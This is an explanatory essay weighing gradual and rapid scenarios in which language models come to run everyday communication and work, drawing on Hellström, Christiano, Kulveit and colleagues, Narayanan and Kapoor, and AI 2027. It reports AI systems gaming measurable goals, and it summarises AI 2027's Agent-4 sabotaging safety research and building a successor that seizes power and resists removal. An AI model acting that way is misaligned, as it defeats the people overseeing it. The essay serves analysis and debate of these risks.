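# Will language models come to run everyday communication and work? A gradual and a rapid scenario, and how to judge them

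## The two scenarios and the claims each depends on

Language models are computer programs that produce and interpret written language. They became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched at the end of 2022, and people now use them to draft emails, summarise documents, write software and run errands such as online shopping. Some writers expect language models to eventually handle most written communication and most of the routine business of households, firms and public offices. There are two accounts of how this could happen. In the gradual scenario, people hand over their writing, reading and errands bit by bit to models not much more capable than today's. In the rapid scenario, AI first takes over AI research and improves quickly, and the resulting systems come to run most things.

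### Language models and agents

A language model is a large network of simple computing units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. Developers feed the network text and have it predict the next fragment. After a wrong guess, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the same mistake less likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of general-purpose AI, this first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Further training makes the text predictor usable by rewarding answers that human raters prefer and, in mathematics or programming, correct answers. Chatbots and writing assistants are products with a model inside. For instance, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and links to other applications.

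An agent is a language model that can carry out tasks as well as write about them, using tools such as a browser, an email account or a means of payment. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines agents by a loop in which they act, observe the result and adjust what they do next. If someone wants a train ticket, a chatbot explains how to buy one, while an agent opens the railway's website, finds the 9.15 full, books the 9.45 and pays.

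### One day in each scenario

Mediation means that a language model stands between people, or between a person and a task, by writing, reading, summarising, deciding or acting. In the gradual scenario, mediation becomes nearly universal through many separate choices, without any leap in what models can do.

On an ordinary weekday in that world, a woman called Marta gets a message from a friend asking about Saturday. Her phone suggests a reply that includes the time and the restaurant, and she sends it unchanged. Her washing machine needs a new door seal, so she photographs the old one. An agent finds the part at three shops and orders the cheapest after she taps "yes". In the evening she applies to the council for a parking permit. Her assistant fills in the form from documents on her phone, a model at the council checks it and drafts a decision, and an official approves it along with sixty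 others. Products already come close to all of this. The Safety Report mentions an agent, Manus, that can make purchases online. In this scenario, many more people would live this way, and they would rarely write the messages or read the forms themselves.

In the rapid scenario, AI takes over AI research and improves itself quickly, and the resulting systems come to run most communication and processes. Marta has the same errands. Her system and her friend's have agreed on a time for Saturday and booked the table, without either person writing to the other. The door seal came last week because the system that looks after the flat predicted the failure. The manufacturer employs no human buyers or schedulers. Marta has no permit form to fill in, because a group of AI systems runs parking for the whole city and redesigned the scheme in the spring. The councillors who oversee it receive a summary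 written by another system. Marta may like this arrangement or resent it. The systems do the council's work better than the council ever did, and only a few years earlier her days were much like today's.

*AI 2027* is a story of the rapid scenario, and *Slopworld 2035* is a dark story of the gradual one, in which people surrender to AI that is "dumber than us". *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, makes nearly the same distinction, between futures in which AI-automated research drives rapid growth in ability and futures in which progress levels off. However, the gradual scenario doesn't require progress to level off, since models may keep improving while people hand over their correspondence. It only requires that the handover not depend on a breakthrough.

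### Four degrees of mediation

"Models mediate everything" can describe very different worlds, depending on how far the hand-over goes.

| Degree | What the person still does | What "models mediate everything" would then mean |
|---|---|---|
| The model suggests | Writes and decides, sometimes taking a suggestion | Every keyboard offers words and replies, and people remain the authors |
| The model drafts and a person approves | Reads the draft, then accepts, changes or rejects it | Models compose most sentences, but a person has stood behind each one |
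| Models write at one end and read at the other | Puts in a few points, or takes out a few points | Long texts pass between machines while people exchange summaries |
| The model acts without approval | Sets a goal and perhaps hears how it went | Messages, purchases and decisions take effect before any person has seen them |

The claim that models will mediate everything would hardly be new at the first degree in the table. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) already said that Gmail's suggested replies and completions had brought AI into millions of conversations. Because the fourth degree would be a drastic change, two people who disagree about the claim may just have different rows of the table in mind.

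The rows do not quite form a single scale, because the third degree concerns where models are placed, while the other three concern how much a person still decides. The two sides of an exchange can also automate different things. A sender may weigh every word of a draft while the recipient's model summarizes it in two lines. Hancock and colleagues therefore treat how much the AI changes a message, how freely it operates, and whether it works for the sender or the receiver as separate questions.

 

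The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces graded scales of this sort back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. For present-day agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. In their example, a user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI, and the agent has the same model and tools at every level. At the lowest level, the user plans the work and the agent suggests search terms. At the highest, the agent delivers a finished report, and the user can only watch the log or press an emergency off-switch.

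Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. If they are right, agents gain autonomy when the people who build, buy and configure them allow it, not simply because models improve. But they also worry that bored users will approve whatever they are shown. If that happens, the second degree in the table becomes the fourth even though nobody has changed a setting.

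The fourth degree is well short of full autonomy. An agent can reach it for a single task, such as paying the gas bill without asking. On one scale listed in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the top level is reserved for a system that performs all tasks without oversight or control. The paper also repeats a 2025 judgement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation.

### Most, all, and the spoken word

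A single handwritten letter of condolence would refute the claim that language models will handle all everyday communication. The claim that they will handle most of it is more worth testing, but the result depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose someone writes her family forty texts of ten words each and has a model write one report of 2,000 words. The model wrote about 2 percent of her messages but 83 percent of her words. Counting hours spent, or weighting each message by its importance, would give other results.

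Writing is also only part of communication. Models can enter speech wherever a device carries it, and Hancock and colleagues expected live audio and video conversation to become AI-mediated too. But even if models wrote every email, they would not mediate a face-to-face conversation unless one of the speakers wore a device that listens and prompts. They might still influence its vocabulary without mediating it, since, as Hancock and colleagues point out, suggested phrases may change the language even of people who never use the tools.

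### What the gradual scenario needs

The gradual scenario rests on five claims.

- Models are good enough and cheap enough for ordinary writing, reading and errands. The bar for a note to the plumber is low, and a model need only clear it with less trouble than writing the note would take.
- People and organisations choose models for most messages and tasks. Ability does not settle this: some people enjoy writing to their friends, and some employers forbid the tools.
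- Models sit at both ends, writing for the sender and reading for the recipient.
- People stop checking what models write, summarise and do on their behalf.
- The change is hard to reverse, because skills fade, experienced staff leave, and procedures come to assume a model on the other side.

Rafi, Krishnamurthy and Balu (2025), in *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication*, describe the both-ends pattern as a cycle of inflation and compression, in which a sender's model expands a few points into formal prose and the recipient's model condenses it back into points. Hellström (2024), in *AI and its consequences for the written word*, imagines the same cycle with a 50-page planning appeal. Neither work sets out to measure how common the pattern is.

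The claim that models will be at both ends of most messages is also more demanding than it looks, because models could write most messages and read most messages without doing both for most of them. If models write 70 percent of messages and read 70 percent, and the two are independent, they do both for only 49 percent (0.7 × 0.7). The overlap could be as low as 40 percent or as high as 70, depending on how often people who write with models correspond with people who read with them.

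If one of the later claims fails, a weaker version of the scenario still holds. If people keep checking carefully, the world stays at the second degree, where models compose most text and people take responsibility for it. If the change is easy to reverse, near-universal mediation might be temporary.

### What the rapid scenario needs

The rapid scenario also rests on five claims, most of them about research.

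- AI can do most AI research. That includes writing code, but also choosing questions, designing experiments and judging whether a result is real.
- This speeds up research as a whole. Projects also wait for chips, long training runs and human decisions, so faster coding need not mean equally faster progress.
- The speed-up feeds itself: better AI makes AI research faster, which makes better AI sooner. This feedback loop is what people mean by an intelligence explosion. If each further improvement is harder to find than the last, the loop can also fizzle out.
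- The result is capable far outside AI research. Skill at improving training code would have to come with, or lead to, skill at settling insurance claims and running a hospital rota.
- The resulting systems end up running everyday processes.

The last claim does not follow from the others. Before even a very capable system can do everyday work, somebody has to connect it to the council's records, give it authority to decide, and change the procedures around it. The speed of diffusion, the spread of a technology into routine use, therefore doesn't depend only on what the technology can do. CFG's slow-progress scenario assumes that fitting AI into complex business processes takes years because of customisation, security reviews and staff training. Far abler systems might shorten all of that, perhaps by doing much of the work themselves, but people would still have to let them. The rapid scenario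 therefore also depends on the gradual scenario's claim about choice, unless the systems act without permission. That exception rests on a separate claim about whether people can keep control of AI, which needs its own evidence.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws a similar contrast between decisive and accumulative catastrophes. A decisive risk involves an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or permanently cripples its prospects, and it begins with a single superintelligent system whose effects spread everywhere at once. An accumulative risk begins with many AI systems whose local effects compound, weakening society through smaller disruptions until some trigger causes a collapse beyond recovery. Vredenburgh has since used this distinction, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, to argue that a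 model of how humanity might survive AI needs to allow for more mechanisms.

The parallel is only partial, because neither scenario about mediation has to end in disaster. Kasirzadeh's illustration of the accumulative path opens in 2040, with AI assistants already central to daily life and mediation nearly universal before the cyberattacks, blackouts and war begin. Her decisive path relies on infrastructure with extensive connections to the superintelligent system, and years of gradual adoption could supply those connections. The two scenarios could therefore happen one after the other.

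### Plausible and probable

A scenario is plausible if each step could follow from the last by known mechanisms. Calling it probable requires a numerical estimate of how likely it is to happen. CFG says it chose its scenarios "not only for plausibility" but also to provoke thought and help policymakers test their plans, which is a reasonable use for a scenario that may well never happen.

A detailed scenario can seem convincing at every step and still be unlikely as a whole, because all the claims it depends on must hold. The probability that five claims all hold is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. If each claim has an 80 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones do, all five have about a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵). At 60 percent per claim, the chance falls to about 8 percent, and at 95 percent it is about 77 percent. These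 figures are illustrations, not estimates for either scenario.

The same arithmetic can also give too low a figure. The steps are not independent, so this happens when someone gives each a cautious probability without assuming that the earlier ones have come true. The list may also leave out other routes to the same outcome, such as employers imposing models on staff who would not have chosen them. Forecasters also need a definite statement to assign a probability to. "In 2035 more than half of work emails in Germany go out in a model's words, after a person has approved them" specifies a date, a place, a unit and a degree of mediation, so a forecaster can estimate its probability and later check whether it came true.

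## Arguments that language models will gradually take over everyday communication

Most written arguments for the gradual scenario start from cost. A model can write a page of presentable prose in seconds for almost nothing, so people need a reason to write it themselves. The arguments differ on what will follow from this and on how good the models have to be.

### The permit appeal

Hellström, a computer scientist at Umeå University in Sweden, expects people to regard writing long texts by hand as exotic and expensive, like clearing a forest with an axe. He also expects people who write less to write worse, and compares them to pilots who rely on the autopilot and forget how to fly.

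In his planning appeal example, a building committee refuses someone a permit. The outraged citizen gives ChatGPT a bullet list of complaints and receives a 50-page appeal. The committee then has ChatGPT summarise the appeal into a bullet list, which may not match the original. The citizen's main point might be that the neighbours got permission for the same extension, but the committee's list might open with general planning principles and leave the neighbours out. The citizen may not have read the appeal either, so it might commit them to arguments they have never considered.

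Hellström concludes from this that "what is not said at all is not thought at all", extending the Swedish poet Esaias Tegnér's line that what is dimly said is dimly thought. This is too strong as a general rule. The citizen thought about the refusal enough to list what was wrong with it, and people think a great deal that they never write down. The claim is more convincing about the thinking that writing forces people to do. Someone who has to argue a case for even two pages may notice that one complaint contradicts another. Hellström gives the example of a researcher who learns a lot by writing a review of a field and can't get that knowledge back by reading a review that ChatGPT wrote. A later section covers experiments on how much people lose when a model writes for them.

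He calls this future "apocalyptic" and also describes a "less apocalyptic" one, in which AI doesn't take over all writing and works more like a poet's muse. People contribute creativity, common sense and an understanding of emotion, and the model finds and adapts what others have written before. He thinks the outcome depends on how much writing people hand over. Some of his precedents are encouraging. Spelling and grammar checkers seem to motivate writers and improve their texts. When AI began to analyse X-ray images, observers expected radiologists to lose their skills, but more recent analyses describe them moving towards checking and monitoring the software. Machines have been able to throw heavy objects further than people for millennia, but crowds still admire a good shot-putter, and readers might similarly value a book because a person wrote it.

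Hellström also lists limits on what people will use models for. Models make false statements, and some companies ban them for fear of leaking secrets. In 2023 they also had no information about events after their training, which matters less now that chatbots can search the web. Two of the limits he lists are more fundamental. Models learn little tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle or how to behave in company, because people find it hard to put into words and so the training texts contain little of it. Models also have no experiences of their own, so they can write about life in prison only by imitating people who have described it.

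These limits matter more for memoirs than for permit applications. Hellström himself says that the lack of first-person experience matters less for factual writing, and most errands call for factual writing. Even in a personal message, the sender can supply the experience and leave the wording to the model. For example, a man can ask his assistant to thank his aunt for coming to the funeral and to mention that he cried during the second hymn.

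### Cheap systems and missing experts

Hellström's models write well. In *Slopworld 2035* the models are mediocre, and organisations hand over the work anyway.

The story begins when a company called Vastum buys an architecture firm and replaces 99 percent of its architects with a chatbot. A property developer, Thom, designs an apartment block by chatting with it. The language model only fills in a form listing rooms and dimensions. A conventional program then assembles the design from stock parts, and underpaid workers in India take over whenever Thom gets frustrated. The design leaves out a boiler room, so a ground-floor flat has to be converted into one at great expense. Mould grows in the other flats, and wheelchair users can't get in. Thom still makes more money than he would have with human architects, because Vastum charges so little. Vastum loses money on the job, but its investors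 hope for profits once it dominates the market. The tenants suffer from the defects, but a housing shortage leaves them little choice.

This could happen with communication too, because the person who chooses the model often isn't the one who has to talk to it. An insurer that answers claims with a poor chatbot saves on salaries, while its customers spend hours explaining their claims to it. Chatbots can therefore spread even if nearly everyone who talks to them would prefer a person.

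Hype drives the rest of the story. Investors have put so much money into AI that companies need it to replace experts before it can do their work. When the experts protest, the companies accuse them of only protecting their jobs. Once most of the experts are gone, few people can tell good work from bad, and the remaining experts spend their time fixing the models' mistakes. The models then get worse, because fewer experts are producing work to train them on. Ordinary readers switch from books to AI-shortened books, then to one-page summaries, and finally ask a chatbot what to think of a book's argument. The story ends when an AI warning system mistakes balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war.

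The story's author backs it up with real cases. In one, a translation company pays a freelancer a lower rate to "proofread" machine translations, although correcting them takes her nearly as long as translating from scratch. This is a single anecdote, about the author's girlfriend, but it shows that an organisation can profit from handing work to a model even when the model does it badly.

The author thinks the full scenario is very unlikely. It requires better AI than existed when the story was written, and a public far more receptive to it. Many people already dislike technology companies, and the author expects a backlash to bring regulation that would make many of the replacements illegal. AI companies were also making large losses, so the money might run out. The story gets around these obstacles by giving a few oligarchs enough power to ignore voters. Jobs can also last longer than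 expected. The author points out that the internet made travel agents unnecessary but eliminated only about half of their jobs. Even so, the author considers the story more likely than a takeover by superintelligent AI.

These doubts count more against the nuclear war scenario than against the apartment block scenario, because voters angry enough to keep chatbots out of missile defence might still put up with one at an insurance company.

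### Goals that are easy to measure

Models could also cause trouble by being very good at what people ask of them. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a slow failure of this kind. He begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Bob can't use trial and error to find out whether electing Alice would help create the society he wants, because nobody can quickly measure the result. Machine learning widens the gap between the two kinds of goals because it can search enormous numbers of strategies for whatever raises a measured score.

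Suppose a council wants letters that solve people's problems, and judges its letter-writing model by how few complaints arrive. Letters so discouraging that people give up would also reduce complaints, and the score wouldn't favor the helpful letters over these. Christiano gives larger examples, in which police forces create a false sense of security and hide their failures, and legislation comes to seem more helpful than it is.

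For a while, people notice such failures and fix the measures. As the system grows more complex, fixing them becomes too hard for human reasoning, and people hand the job to systems that also work by trial and error towards a measurable goal. Christiano doubts there would be a single moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for some time.

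He later explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) why people might be unable to go back. If the world delegated its work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, he said, people would have no other way to get it done, and the AI systems together could stop anyone who tried to remove them.

This kind of irreversibility is much more drastic than forgetting how to write a letter, and it requires far more capable systems than the gradual scenario does. In the comments under *What failure looks like*, Christiano wrote that he expected potentially catastrophic AI to arrive only shortly before the "singularity", a period of runaway technological change. The slow failure he described could therefore look brief to an onlooker. His story falls somewhere between the gradual and the rapid scenario.

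Another commenter, Carl Shulman, doubted that a halfway state could last. He argued that if people still had fairly trustworthy AI, they would use it to build more trustworthy AI and to undo damage such as feeds designed to maximise clicks. If they had already lost the power to do that, they would go on to lose nearly all control. Christiano had written earlier in the same exchange that people avoid the catastrophe in his median outcome, and his story describes how things would go if they failed.

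### When each hand-over makes sense on its own

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of why people might keep giving up control even if they can see that they are losing it. The paper starts by distinguishing the explicit influence people have over economies and states, as when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, from the implicit influence they have because those systems need them. A government that depends on its workers' taxes has a reason to educate them and keep them fairly content. If its revenue came from taxing AI companies' profits instead, it would have less reason to, even if everyone could still vote. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the implicit influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

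Competition then gradually weakens both kinds. A firm that has a person check every decision is slower and more expensive than a rival that lets AI decide. AI systems work around the clock, and a firm can copy them for the price of the computing power, without paying a minimum wage or social security contributions. Firms also stop training people for work they expect AI to do soon, which leaves fewer people who can do it. This could happen even if AI never became good enough to do the work, because managers only have to expect that it will.

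An invented example shows how sensible choices can add up to a bad result. A hundred firms each employ someone to approve what their AI does. A firm that drops the approval step saves 5 units of money, but it also makes the economy slightly harder for people to steer, which costs every firm 0.1. The firm comes out 4.9 ahead whatever the others do, so they all drop the step. Each firm then saves 5 but loses 10 from the hundred decisions combined. But if the shared cost is only 0.03, each firm saves 5 and loses 3, so dropping the step leaves them all better off. The argument therefore depends on the size of the shared cost, which is much harder to observe than a saving on salaries.

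The same pressure can affect people's private lives. Once much of social life and entertainment runs through AI, people who avoid it miss more and more. Kulveit and colleagues imagine parts of culture that people can reach only through AI, much as they need lawyers to deal with the legal system. A permit office could become hard to reach without AI even if nobody intended it. If the council builds its model to read forms produced by AI assistants, a handwritten letter will have to wait for the one official who still handles post. AI also offers patience and affection, which other people can give only in limited amounts.

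The milder of their outcomes might be quite pleasant. Human culture could flourish while losing its influence. They compare this to the Indigenous cultures of North America, many of which now have better tools and wider distribution for their art but remain marginal within modern states.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual change with a radical outcome. Their argument doesn't require a sudden jump in what AI can do, but it does assume that AI eventually becomes more competitive than people in almost every role. If models don't get much better than today's, the argument applies only to work where they can already compete, which includes a good deal of correspondence and form-filling. Governments and economies would still depend on human workers.

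### Resistance

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that people in these scenarios resist too little. In Jedlička's view, Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh in her account of accumulating risks, include feedback that makes matters worse but none that holds the process back. Yet people have often organised against new machines. The Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, English farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers demanded rules on AI in 2023. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make it easier for them to organise. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. For instance, the European Union's social protections might soften job losses, while China's government can control both how organisations use AI and what the public hears about it.

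This is a good objection to the idea that the hand-over is inevitable, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Some of his other material supports the gradual scenario. He cites the 1846 law that settled Britain's dispute over the width of railway tracks as an early decision that steered a whole industry, and he expects early decisions about AI to have lasting effects too.

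The scenarios also contain some answers to him. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that grow rich by replacing people to spend some of the money influencing politics and public opinion, which would weaken the institutions people might use to resist. Christiano's scenario includes populist movements and even states that slow the adoption of AI, but he expects those states to fall behind economically and militarily. That may be true of a country that keeps AI out of its factories and its army, but it is less obvious for a country whose officials only write their own letters.

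### Slow diffusion and human control

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) offers a more direct challenge. Its authors, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to transform society. They distinguish between the invention of new AI methods, the development of products, adoption by individuals and firms, and wider diffusion. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan follows one case through these stages: language models are invented, a company builds a code editor on them, individuals begin to make simple apps, and eventually people adapt to extremely personalised software.

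Different things limit the speed of each stage. A method can improve suddenly, but a product also has to work outside the laboratory. A sepsis prediction tool made by the company Epic seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results depended partly on doctors having spotted the infection first.

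Organisations also have to change before a new technology is much use to them. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, the benefits of electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines and find new ways to organise and train their workers. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is tacit, like the skills on Hellström's list, so each organisation may have to work out its own uses for AI.

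Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust headline adoption figures. In August 2024, 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but most used it rarely, so it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours.

All of this matters less for everyday messages than for hospitals. A clumsy reply to a dinner invitation doesn't injure anyone, using a model to write it requires no regulator's approval, and the sender already owns a phone. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves name copywriters and translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses. Slow diffusion is also compatible with the gradual scenario, which has no deadline. Electricity did transform factories, though it took decades. Similarly, council officials might draft emails with a model this year, while the appeals procedure might take another fifteen years to change.

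The sharper disagreement is about control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in charge and spend a growing part of their working time controlling AI. As automation lowers the cost of some tasks, they expect people to move to tasks that machines don't yet do. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they distinguish capability from power. A system may be extremely good at judging permit applications but have no authority to approve them.

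Their example of people regaining control is the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices that observers blame partly on automated trading. Afterwards, regulators brought in curbs such as circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too violently. This example counters the argument about competition, because a circuit breaker stops everyone at once, so no trader loses money to the others by slowing down alone. If a rule made all hundred firms in the earlier example keep their approval step, each would be 5 units better off than after the race. Such a rule is much harder to enforce between countries.

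Putting people formally in charge is not enough, though. The official who approves sixty drafts along with Marta's parking permit spends the day controlling AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor predict. But the official may approve them without reading them, like the bored users Feng and colleagues worry about, so the prediction is reassuring only to the extent that people check carefully.

### Replies and counter-replies

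Some of the replies point to how fast AI has spread. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported in its Economic Index (2025) that 40 percent of US employees used AI at work, up from 20 percent in 2023, and that AI had reached adoption rates in two years that took the internet about five. It also reported that AI use was concentrated in a few regions and tasks. Counts of users also don't measure how much each person uses AI, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to such figures.

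*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, treats how fast AI will spread as one of the central disagreements and calls the current evidence mixed. The argument that much more capable systems could speed up their own adoption lends little support to the gradual scenario, because that scenario does not depend on such systems.

Other critics object to the word "normal". *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* points out that the view seems to lead, within a few decades, to systems that could substitute for people in much of what they do, and that this would not be normal. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and that superintelligent AI may bring enormous changes. The first argument isn't evidence either way, since a comforting claim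 can be correct. The second is a real disagreement, but Narayanan and Kapoor reject its premise because they consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent.

They have since published a guide to their position. According to the summary in daily.dev's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they find it hard to reach a middle ground with *AI 2027* because the two sides make fundamentally different assumptions about cause and effect in technology and society. The two sides may disagree less about everyday communication. Both could accept that models will write most office email by 2040 and still disagree about whether the people in the office will control the models.

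### What a story can establish

A written scenario can show how a mechanism would work. The story of Thom and his tenants, for example, shows how a bad product could drive out a good one. Writing a scenario out in full also exposes its assumptions. Vastum sells at a loss, so the plot depends on patient investors, and the author lists financing among the reasons for doubt.

None of this establishes how likely the scenario is. A story has to commit to one particular course of events. *Slopworld 2035* warns that readers of fiction suspend their disbelief, but judging a forecast requires the opposite. Wei Dai, another commenter on Christiano's post, worried that a single vivid story would stick in readers' minds and make them forget the other ways things could go wrong. Christiano himself wrote in the post that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor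 describe their own future as the median outcome, but they haven't tried to quantify probabilities either. A reader who finds Hellström's permit appeal convincing still has to find out how many committees summarise appeals with a model, and how often the summaries omit a detail like the neighbours' extension.

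## Arguments that AI will improve itself rapidly

The rapid scenario goes back to an argument that the British mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design a still better one. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He thought people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

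The argument doesn't show how much better each machine is than the last. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points to some score of ability, the next 5, the next 2.5, and so on. The machines keep improving forever, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the speed of improvement as the effort that goes into improving the system divided by its resistance to improvement. More capable AI adds to the effort, but progress still slows if resistance grows faster than effort.

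### Millions of copies

Recent versions of the argument require a less capable machine than Good's did. AI only has to be skilled at AI research, because a company can then run a great many copies of it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes this case in detail. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the neural networks behind today's models, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

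Chan and colleagues estimate how many researchers the AI copies would amount to. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, per day. In one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on attempts lasting up to eight hours, a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, giving a range of 2 million to 200 million, while the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI reaches the level of human experts without costing more to run than today's models.

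Chan and co-authors define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that fits years of AI progress into months or less. They focus on software because a company can put a better model to work on research almost immediately, whereas better chips need factories that take years to build. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, had already argued that AI improving its own software could keep accelerating progress without any additional chips. Both are also co-authors of Chan's paper, so it partly restates their earlier argument.

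### From coder to researcher in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025, presents the argument as a month-by-month story. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI agents mainly to speed up its own research. The story expresses the speedup as a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a week of research with AI produces as much progress in algorithms as a week and a half without it.

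| Date in the story | System | Ability at AI research | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Solves well-specified coding problems quickly but loses its way in long tasks | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Nearly matches the best engineers, with weaker judgement about what to study | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Outperforms the best human coders | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | Leaves most of OpenBrain's human researchers with nothing useful to add | 10 |
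| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Outperforms every human AI researcher | 50 |

In March, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at 30 times human speed. Research goes only four times as fast, because faster coding doesn't supply more chips or better ideas. OpenBrain then uses its coders to build exercises that teach the model the missing skills, turning it from an automated coder into an automated researcher. For example, a thousand copies of the model might get a few hundred chips and a research problem, and score higher for more impressive results.

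By June the company is making about a year's worth of progress in algorithms every month. But algorithms account for only about half of AI progress in the story. The other half comes from adding computing power, which continues at its usual pace, so overall progress is about five times as fast as normal. In December OpenBrain has a superintelligence, a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

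In this scenario, daily life changes more slowly than AI research. In July OpenBrain releases a cheaper model, Agent-3-mini, and 10 percent of Americans consider an AI a close friend. By October AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, but unemployment has risen by only 1 percent. OpenBrain's human researchers are almost redundant by this point, while somebody like Marta might have a better assistant and a few worried friends.

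When AI 2027 was published, it gave 2027 as the most likely single year, but its median estimates were somewhat later. It also put the plausible pace of that year's events at up to about five times faster or slower.

### The two endings

Training has rewarded Agent-4 mainly for succeeding at tasks, and OpenBrain could check its honesty only in narrow areas. Agent-4 ends up with goals that differ from those in OpenBrain's written specification. Staff find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research, and someone leaks their memo about it to the press. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

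In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 gains power mostly by being useful. Members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders consult it for hours every day, and people who refuse to use it lose out to rivals who use it. By mid-2028 it still needs permission for important decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations. It runs new industrial zones, directing human builders through their phones and augmented-reality glasses, and by the end of the year these zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 leaders and managers do their jobs only as a formality, and most other people live comfortably on a basic income. In 2030 a successor that Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart designed together kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

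In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory of Agent-4's copies, brings in outside safety researchers and questions isolated copies until their accounts contradict each other. It then shuts Agent-4 down and replaces it with Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 speeds up research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the President has the company take over most of its American rivals' computing power, which raises its share of the world's AI chips from 20 to 50 percent. The project eventually builds a superintelligence that stays under human control, but most of the power belongs to a small committee of company leaders and officials. They release the superintelligence to the public and use their power largely well, and the economy grows rapidly.

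In the race ending, people hand authority to AI much as they do in the gradual scenario. AI 2027 says its plot would still work if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. Superintelligence makes the hand-over faster and much harder to undo, but people in the story still have to give the system its authority.

They might also refuse to let the loop start. Kokotajlo's team has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario of what they think should happen. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of cautious work.

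### When the loop speeds up

In a simple mathematical model of the explosion, the number of chips stays fixed, and software efficiency is the amount of AI work those chips can do. The explosion depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling all past research doubles efficiency twice. If *r* is 0.5, it produces half a doubling, which multiplies efficiency by about 1.4.

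To double efficiency once, researchers have to multiply the total research so far by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But once AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers that fit on the same chips. Twice as many researchers finish the same work in half the time, so:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r) / 2

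At *r* = 1.5, 2^(1/r) is about 1.59, and half of that is 0.79. Each doubling takes 59 percent more research than the last, but the larger workforce still finishes it in 79 percent of the time, so progress accelerates. At *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much research and 1.35 times as long, so progress slows. At *r* = 1, every doubling takes the same time. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months, a figure chosen for illustration.

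| *r* | Length of the first five doublings, in months | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6, 4.8, 3.8, 3.0, 2.4 | 20 months |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 months |
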